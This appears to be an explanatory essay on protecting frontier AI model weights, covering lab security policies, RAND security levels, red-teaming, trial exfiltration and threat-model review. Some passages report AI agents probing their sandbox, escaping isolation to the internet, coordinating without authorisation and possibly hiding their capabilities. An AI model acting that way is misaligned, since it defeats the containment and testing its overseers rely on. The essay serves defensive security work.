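Anthropic has been unusually explicit about which attackers its defences are not meant to stop. In May 2025, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, and described the security measures as protecting weights "against non-state threat actors". Its policy excluded state programmes that specifically targeted the company, as well as around ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

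On 14 May, Anthropic widened its policy's exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The similar names of Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 can therefore mislead, because SL3 covers insiders in general. Anthropic's policy would probably still have covered an opportunist like Linwei Ding, but it might not have covered a researcher who knew how to avoid the company's monitoring.

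Anthropic excluded the strongest attackers because, according to its planned tests, the model shouldn't add much to their ability to do harm. That makes sense for a threat such as biological weapons, where a state may already have the expertise. It is less convincing for a model that speeds up AI research, since a state with plenty of processors could gain more from it than a criminal group could.

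The structure of the policy has since changed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original approach as a set of if-then commitments, under which Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had also committed to pause if it couldn't introduce them in time. In February 2026, Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy, arguing that less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and risk reports with external review. The safety levels now appear in an appendix. To find out which attackers a particular model is protected against, readers therefore need to check the risk reports as well as the policy.

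OpenAI bases its security requirements on what its models can do. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, a High rating in biology and chemistry, cyber attacks or AI self-improvement triggers security measures. For self-improvement, High means the model helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career engineer would have in 2024. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the higher Critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

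A capability threshold determines when a lab has to strengthen its defences, but not which attackers those defences should stop. Two labs could introduce "security measures" at the same threshold, with one preparing for criminals and the other for intelligence agencies.

In 2026, OpenAI has given more attention to the threat from its own models. In May, its *Frontier Governance Framework* listed loss of control alongside cyber attacks, weapons and harmful manipulation. After the Hugging Face incident, the company tightened the isolation of its research systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that by August OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework.

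Other companies tend to be less specific. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, including measures against the theft or escape of models. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, so outsiders can't tell what the companies have promised to do.

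These scores measure written commitments, and a company's actual security may be better or worse than its policy suggests. Three of the study's authors also helped write the risk framework behind the criteria, which borrow heavily from older industries such as nuclear power. Even so, a company that matched its best peer on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. The study predates the 2026 policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

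### Should labs prepare for SL5 now?

A lab can change its password rules in a week, but it can't add tamper protection to chips it has already installed. Thiergart and colleagues therefore urge labs to start on buildings, chips and vetting before they know whether they will need SL5. This lets a lab move quickly later without imposing the full restrictions on its researchers today.

The value of that option is easy to illustrate. Suppose preparation costs $1 billion, and a lab thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that it will need SL5 in 2029. Preparation pays for itself if having SL5 on time, instead of several years late, would avoid losses of more than $4 billion:

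$1 billion ÷ 0.25 = $4 billion

The main danger is that the lab builds the wrong thing. Thiergart and colleagues haven't yet decided how low the bandwidth limit should be, how much shielding the racks need, or whether an enclave requires its own rack, room or building. A data centre finished in 2027 might fail a standard completed in 2028. If distributed training turns out to be compatible with SL5, a lab that put everything on one site would have constrained itself needlessly.

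This objection applies much more to construction than to cheaper preparations. A lab can tell chip companies what it will need, choose sites with room for extra protection, and start training staff to do vetting without settling every detail. It should probably do these things now and delay the most expensive building work until the standard is more stable, as long as it can still meet the 2029 date.

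### Would a lower level be enough?

Many successful attacks exploit ordinary mistakes, and SL1 to SL3 address most of these at a much lower cost than the higher levels. RAND generally recommends that an organisation get the measures at one level working well before it invests in the next. Shielding racks is a poor use of money while an administrator's password is still in a shared document. OpenAI's experience in July 2026 supports this recommendation, since a shared credential and an alarm that failed to stop a test contributed to the breach.

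Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also think a company could reach ISL3 without changing beyond recognition. Higher levels would restrict where people travel, what they publish and whom they can talk to about their work. If a lab introduces these rules badly, researchers may look for ways around them or leave for a competitor, taking their knowledge with them.

The number of attackers a lab stops is a poor measure of its security. If a lab faces 100 operations in a year and defeats the 97 weakest, any of the other three could still take the weights, and one copy is enough. RAND warns that strength in one area doesn't compensate for a gap in another, so even an excellent network defence won't stop a bribed technician.

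The lower levels may also become less adequate over time. AI agents let criminals buy skilled labour cheaply, so measures that could stop a syndicate in 2024 may not stop it in 2028. The basics should therefore come first, but mastering them gives a lab a good defence against criminals and only a partial one against a determined state.

### Should labs plan for theft?

Some security specialists doubt that any lab can keep a file from a top state for years while using it every day. In 2024, RAND considered it infeasible to protect an internet-connected system from a determined, capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. Time also favours the attacker. If a lab keeps the annual chance of theft down to 20 per cent, and each year is independent, the chance of at least one theft in five years is 67 per cent:

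1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

On this view, a lab should plan its response to a theft before one happens. It would need to know whom to tell, how to confirm which model the thief has, and how the theft should affect its plans. Governments would need to prepare for an adversary with the same model. A lab that assumes its defences will hold may postpone these decisions until the stolen model is already in use.

However, a lab may not need to protect a particular model for five years. If a newer model overtakes it after one year, the chance of losing it while it is most valuable is only 20 per cent. Delaying theft by even a few months can matter when models are improving quickly. Better defences also force a state to use scarce people and secret techniques, which it then can't use against other targets. Even the most capable states can run only a handful of OC5 operations, so defences that make theft require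 one could reduce the number of labs they attack.

This reply works better for ordinary commercial models than for one that can automate research. A thief could use such a model for a few months to make better ones, and would keep that advantage after the original became obsolete. Response plans also can't undo a theft, because a lab can't recall a copied model the way it can change a stolen password. They are worthwhile at every security level, but they are a weak reason to accept a higher chance of theft.

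### Research, secrecy and power

Heavy security makes some safety research harder. People who study a model's internal workings need to see its activity in detail, and under the draft SL5 standard they do this work inside the enclaves. The enclaves run only tested and signed code, so a ten-minute check that needs a new program could take days. If safety researchers face this delay while other teams work outside the enclaves, capabilities could advance faster than the understanding of how to control them.

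Secrecy could also concentrate power. If only a few dozen cleared people at one company know what its best model can do, the public, the courts and most of the company's own staff have little chance to question how those people use it. The concern is greatest for automated research, where those few could direct the equivalent of a large workforce. Some ISL4 measures, such as company review of what staff publish, would make it harder for staff to warn outsiders.

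Weak security doesn't necessarily spread power more fairly, because whoever is best at stealing models will often be an intelligence service with even less public oversight than the lab. RAND thinks copy-resistant interfaces can ease much of the conflict between security and productivity. A lab could sign a broad set of research tools in advance, so that only unusual experiments have to wait for a signature.

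Labs can also deliberately protect oversight. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include a reporting channel and protections for whistleblowers from ISL2 onwards. Cleared outside reviewers could examine a secret project without revealing its methods. These safeguards need as much planning as the security measures, because a company under attack will find it easy to treat every outsider as a risk. The objection is therefore a good reason to design security that allows for research and oversight, but it doesn't justify leaving the weights easy to steal.

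Competition creates a different problem, because a lab that accepts burdensome restrictions may fall behind one that doesn't. This was the core of Anthropic's argument for rewriting its policy in 2026. But every lab can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will adopt the restrictions. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies already measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. A shared requirement would remove much of this disadvantage among the labs it covered, but they could still fall behind labs in other countries.

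### What can governments contribute?

A company can check references and criminal records, but it can't look through a government's intelligence files to see whether an applicant has met a foreign spy. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that labs may need classified contracts, agreements to share information, or new legal powers to vet staff well enough for SL5. Governments also have stronger encryption equipment than private companies can normally buy, and may know about attacks that have never been made public.

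Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society what the field should do first. The respondents ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important task. Such a strategy would aim to impose consequences on a state even if its attack succeeded, which no company can do alone. They ranked sharing threat intelligence and incident reports second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. They also favoured joint public and private investment in measures that a company couldn't justify commercially.

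Three of the people who wrote the report work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI labs, and some of these priorities would benefit them. Standards for such tests, for example, ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues disclose this interest, and RAND arranged an independent review. The conflict of interest matters less for the top-ranked priority, a national deterrence strategy, which Irregular couldn't sell.

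Government help doesn't guarantee security. Ana Montes spied for Cuba while working as an American intelligence analyst, and RAND cites press reports of major breaches at the NSA and the CIA. Requiring security clearances can also shut out foreign researchers, on whom AI labs depend. A lab that relies on its government for vetting and equipment may struggle to refuse officials who want access to a model or a say in how the lab uses it.

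A threat model should also consider the lab's own government as a possible adversary. RAND warns that labs will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets at home. If the same government vets the staff, supplies the encryption equipment and can compel the company to cooperate, several layers of security depend on its good faith. At SL5, labs still have few realistic substitutes for the government's intelligence. They could limit their dependence by accepting warnings about attackers while keeping control of their keys, and by asking for published legal limits on what officials can demand.

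### Facts and values

The dispute is partly about how likely a state is to get through a particular set of defences and how much an isolated network slows research. Both are questions of fact, even if much of the evidence on the first is secret. A lab could measure the slowdown by giving similar projects to teams inside and outside a prototype isolated network and comparing how long they take. Anthropic has built such prototypes but hasn't published the size of the slowdown.

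Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same measurements. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts who wanted strong protection for insights generally accepted that it would be expensive, while those who stressed the expense generally accepted the security need. They differed over whether the benefits justified the costs. A simple inequality separates the two kinds of question:

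Δp × H > C

Extra security is worthwhile when Δp × H > C, where Δp is the reduction in the annual chance of theft, H is the harm a theft would cause, and C is the annual cost of the extra security, including slower research. Evidence can narrow the range for Δp and C. If moving from SL3 to SL5 would reduce the annual chance of theft by 10 percentage points and cost $2 billion a year, it is worthwhile if H exceeds $20 billion.

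H depends partly on facts too, such as what the model can do and whether the thief has enough processors to run it. It also depends on judgements about whose losses count and how bad it is for a capability to spread. A company that considers only its own sales may put H below $20 billion. Someone who thinks the model could help kill thousands of people would put it far higher, and might object to expressing it in dollars. A supporter of open models might believe that wider access does more good than harm, in which case H could be negative and the extra security would have no public benefit.

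A company pays for its own security, but other people would suffer much of the harm if a dangerous model were stolen. The company's shareholders and the public can therefore reach different conclusions from the same threat model. If the company considers only its own losses, it will tend to choose a level of security that is too low for everyone else.

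## How can a lab find out that its threat model is wrong?

A lab can choose sensible defences for every threat it has listed and still lose its weights because its threat model is wrong. This can happen in three ways, and each needs a different fix.

The threat model may leave out an adversary or an asset. For example, a lab that lists its weights, code and credentials but forgets the programs that score its models' answers has no reason to check who can edit those programs. To fix the omission, the team has to go back to its list of losses and derive the threats again.

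A threat model may include the right threat but contain a false assumption about a defence, such as OpenAI's assumption that the package mirror was a safe intermediary. The team then has to change the defence and look for other places that depend on the same assumption.

The threat model may also have gone out of date. Suppose a lab gives a dashboard access to training results in March and lets contractors view the dashboard in May. Each change looks harmless to the team that makes it, but together they open a route out of the cluster. OpenAI says that accidental gaps often arise when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks.

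### What each test can find

| Test | What happens | Error it exposes best | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Specialists look for exploitable flaws in an agreed set of systems | A false assumption about one defence | Systems outside the agreed set |
| Red team | Testers imitate a named adversary and pursue a goal, such as copying the weights | A false assumption about how defences work together | Adversaries nobody has named |
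| Trial exfiltration | Staff try to send out a harmless file as large as the weights | A false assumption about rate limits or detection | Sabotage and the theft of short secrets |
| Near-miss review | Staff work out what an odd event could have led to | A missing adversary or asset | Events nobody recorded |
| Automated agents | AI agents keep trying to break each stated invariant | A model that has gone out of date | Invariants nobody has written down |

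A penetration test usually misses whatever the threat model missed, because the lab uses the model to decide which systems to test. A red team is freer to find a forgotten route, since it has a goal instead of a list of systems. Imitating a specific adversary helps. A lab worried about another Linwei Ding could give a tester an ordinary engineer's account and see how many confidential files they can copy to a personal account before anyone asks about it.

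A trial exfiltration tests the staff as well as the network. The lab can also use it to estimate the daily chance that someone notices and stops a theft, which the earlier calculations had to assume. Suppose a lab runs ten unannounced trials of a day each, and staff stop three. The best estimate is then 30 per cent a day. At that rate, a thief who needs 9.3 days to send the compressed weights would succeed about 4 per cent of the time. But with only ten trials, the true daily chance could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 per cent, so the thief's chance of success could be anywhere from about half to almost nothing.

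Near misses are especially useful for finding adversaries that nobody listed, because they don't depend on the team's imagination. They help only if staff ask what an event would have made possible, as well as what damage it did. After missing the warnings before the July attack, OpenAI is writing rules that require certain behaviour to be escalated. Its examples include unauthorised coordination between agents and attempts to get around a boundary, which would cover failed attempts too.

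Automated agents are useful mainly because they are quick. If a gap opens at a random time, a yearly test finds it after six months on average, while an hourly check that can detect it finds it after half an hour. OpenAI argues that organisations should have their own red-team agents attack their key invariants continuously. OpenAI was still working towards this in August 2026, and its existing security and red teams were doing the initial assessments.

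These agents need as much time as the models they stand in for. OpenAI found that the longer a model could work on a task in ExploitGym, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. A boundary that holds through ten minutes of probing every hour may therefore fail during a day-long run.

A red-team agent may also be bad at its job, or may hide what it can do. The lab can check by planting faults in a copy of the environment. If the agent finds 18 out of 20, the lab has some reason to trust it to find faults of that kind, but not kinds that the lab's engineers didn't think to plant.

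### Why a clean result proves little

OpenAI brought a rebuilt mirror online early on 6 July 2026. Later that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. About 35 hours later, agents were on the internet again. The failures had shown only that those three requests didn't work, not that every request would fail.

The same problem affects expensive tests. Five testers who work full-time for four weeks put in 800 hours. An OC5 operation, on the earlier estimate of 1,000 people for three years, puts in 6 million. Suppose the lab has a serious flaw that takes an average of 10,000 skilled hours to find, with the same chance of success in every hour. The testers' chance of finding it is:

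1 − e^(−800 ÷ 10,000) ≈ 8%

The lab would therefore receive a clean report 92 per cent of the time, even though an OC5 attacker would almost certainly find the flaw. The attacker may also know techniques that the testers have never seen, and can bribe or threaten people in ways that legitimate testers are not allowed to.

A lab can get around part of this problem by giving its testers what a stronger attacker would obtain. It might give them an administrator's password, the full network diagram or control of the package mirror, and see whether they can reach the weights. If they can't, the lab has evidence that its security doesn't depend on keeping that password secret or protecting that mirror. This kind of test would also show whether OpenAI's new isolation holds after an attacker has taken over one service or machine.

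A report of a clean test should state who the testers were imitating, how many hours they spent and what they started with. Without these details, a reader can't tell whether the lab resisted a serious attack or a brief one.

### How much do people miss?

A team also needs to know how far to trust its list of threats. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen measured this for STRIDE in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, using 57 master's students in 14 teams. The students attended lectures on the method, then analysed an online publishing system for newspapers over a four-hour session and about ten days of homework.

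For the first ten teams, two experts decided which threats in STRIDE's published catalogue applied to the system and compared them with each team's report. On average, a team found 21 of these threats, missed 39 and reported five that were wrong. The average team missed 64 per cent of the applicable threats, and 19 per cent of the threats it reported were wrong. Four more teams analysed a version that already had logins and access rules. They missed 69 per cent of the applicable threats, and 24 per cent of the threats they reported were wrong.

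Results varied widely around the averages. One team found 53 threats and missed two, but also reported 15 false alarms, while another found eight and missed 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students rated the work as easy or of normal difficulty and didn't realise how much they had missed. Among the first ten teams, those that found the search for threats harder tended to do better, so a team's confidence in its threat model is poor evidence that the model is complete.

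The participants were students working on one system, and experienced security staff might do better. But the study could also understate the problem, because the experts counted a threat as missed only if it was in STRIDE's catalogue. A team that found every threat in the catalogue would have scored 100 per cent even if it had overlooked a new kind of adversary that the catalogue didn't cover.

Scandariato and colleagues looked for patterns in the two categories with the most omissions and found no particular threat that teams kept forgetting. This suggests that a lab could gain a lot by having several teams work separately and then merging their lists. If three teams each find 36 per cent of the threats independently, together they find:

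1 − 0.64³ ≈ 74%

STRIDE still improved the students' thinking. Before using it, the last four teams had no plan for the failure of an access rule. Afterwards, they added second layers of defence, such as encrypting stored data in case an insider got past the rules.

Finding the serious threats also matters more than finding many. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) compared two techniques in an industrial case study. Participants who considered risk from the start found twice as many high-priority threats as those who left it until last. The second group found more minor threats and finished earlier. This modestly supports beginning with the losses that matter most.

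### Can language models do better?

In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) checked threat models against a different reference, a set of 70 security flaws that the makers of two applications had included deliberately. They counted how many of these flaws each of two tools predicted from diagrams and descriptions. Their own tool, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5, predicted 65. Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool predicted 39 and missed all ten flaws in a bank's AI customer support.

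The comparison favours the language model in several ways. Adamov and colleagues developed the winning tool, and its total combines two runs on the larger application. The researchers didn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every imaginable threat would have scored 100 per cent. GPT-5 may also have seen the applications in training, though the researchers renamed them to reduce this risk.

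*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) reached a much less favourable conclusion. It compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that use biometric authentication. The tools performed relatively poorly, especially at finding the threats that experts had found. One plausible reason for the difference is that practice applications contain textbook flaws, whereas an expert's findings often depend on the details of a particular system. A research cluster is more like the second case.

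Language models can also miss the later consequences of an attack. *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested how well five models classified threats to 5G mobile networks, and the best accuracy was 72 per cent, according to Carleton University. Almost all the models' answers classed eavesdropping on an unprotected link as information disclosure only, overlooking the spoofing and tampering that could follow. This is a serious weakness for a lab, where real attacks chain several steps, but the test covered few threats and used models from early 2025.

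Better models won't help if the method they follow doesn't cover the threat. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) applied three threat-modelling methods to a system with generative AI and found that the methods gave limited support for threats from agentic behaviour, which were the threats that mattered most in July 2026.

Using one language model to check a threat model written by another takes little effort but is risky. *ThreatForest* (2026), which describes a tool that generates attack trees and a panel of language models that scores them, warns that the panel can have the same blind spots as the generator. A lab's own past incidents provide a better test. The lab can give the system diagram from before an incident to people or tools without information about what happened, and check whether any of them lists the route the attacker took.

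### Letting outsiders check

Outsiders are more likely to question an assumption that everyone in a company shares. Companies' written commitments to internal checks also seem weak. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the 12 companies they assessed scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the physical infrastructure they run on. The European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Companies can show compliance by signing a code of practice, under which they give the EU's AI Office their safety frameworks. They are also asked to specify which attackers their security is meant to stop, so an official can at least notice if an obvious one is missing.

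The Commission's 2026 requests to companies about their security practices can reveal gaps or contradictions in the same way. But a written answer describes what a company believes about its defences, and an official can't tell from reading it whether that belief is true.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks, including how they manage risks from models used only inside the company. A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law also gives companies a reason to make only vague commitments, which are hard to violate.

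Independent audits under Illinois's SB 315 don't start until 2028. They will be most useful for finding errors in a lab's threat model if the auditors can choose what to test. An auditor who only checks whether a lab has followed its own security plan could approve every item without noticing that the plan omits an adversary.

Evaluators who work inside a company can see more than a regulator who reads its documents. The four organisations that OpenAI invited in November 2026 could discover that a model is a more dangerous adversary than the company assumed. OpenAI also had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings about the July incident, but that kind of investigation can't replace testing before a breach.

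### Secrecy and checking

Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep some details of their defences secret. This secrecy makes an attack harder to plan, but it also prevents outside researchers from spotting mistakes.

The classic argument for openness is the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 claim that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. A lab can replace a stolen key in minutes, but it can't quickly change the layout of a cluster, which hundreds of current and former employees may know. Its coding agents may also have access to the layout, because they help write the configuration files. A lab should therefore assume that a serious attacker has the network diagram, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design also implies.

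Kerckhoffs's principle works well for defences that physically or mathematically prevent something. A 1-megabit connection carries no more data when the thief knows its speed. The principle works less well for detection, because a thief who knows that the alarm sounds at 10 gigabytes a day can send nine without setting it off. OpenAI is adding tripwires that rely on deception. One might be a fake password that no honest user would try. Such tripwires are useless against someone who knows where they are.

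Publishing a design also gives attackers a head start, even if the design is sound. Real systems contain flaws that neither the lab nor its reviewers have found. An attacker needs only one of them, and a public list of software versions shows where to look. A well-studied cipher is small enough for outsiders to examine thoroughly, but a research cluster changes every week, so outside reviewers might never catch up.

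The lab can apply the principle to detection by treating alarm thresholds and tripwires like keys. Few people should know them, and the lab should change them regularly and whenever someone who knows them leaves. If the lab can't change a threshold without rebuilding the system, the defence depends too much on secrecy.

A lab could still publish a good deal safely. It could name the attackers it does and doesn't try to stop, list its main assumptions, and report how many trial thefts staff noticed and how long they took to respond. A few outside reviewers could see the thresholds in confidence and publish their conclusions. Some of this is possible even for defences against states. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues describes the adversary, the main security measures and the unresolved questions, and invites evidence that would change the requirements.

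Confidential review has weaknesses too. Reviewers paid by the lab may hesitate to criticise it, and the public can't check conclusions drawn from secret evidence. It would help if reviewers could publish their findings without the lab's approval, apart from an agreed list of details such as thresholds and unpatched flaws.

### When to revise the model

A yearly review is too slow for a system that changes every week. The lab should decide in advance which events require a revision, and give one person the job of noticing them. The following are good candidates:

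- A new model does much better than its predecessor at finding software flaws, or gets more time, tools or copies. The team should repeat its escape tests before the model starts work.
- A person or an agent gets past a boundary, even if no harm results. The team should identify the assumption that failed and every other defence that relies on it.
- Someone connects two systems, adds a shared service or approves an exception to the allowlist.
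- A supplier suffers a breach or changes owner.
- The lab decides to use its best model for internal research instead of selling access to it, which makes the weights more valuable to a state.
- New research changes a number in a calculation, for example by showing that a thief can compress a very large model 30-fold instead of tenfold.
- An attack elsewhere causes one of the listed losses without meeting a condition that the team considered necessary.
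- Six months pass without any of these events, which in a busy lab probably means that nobody is recording them.
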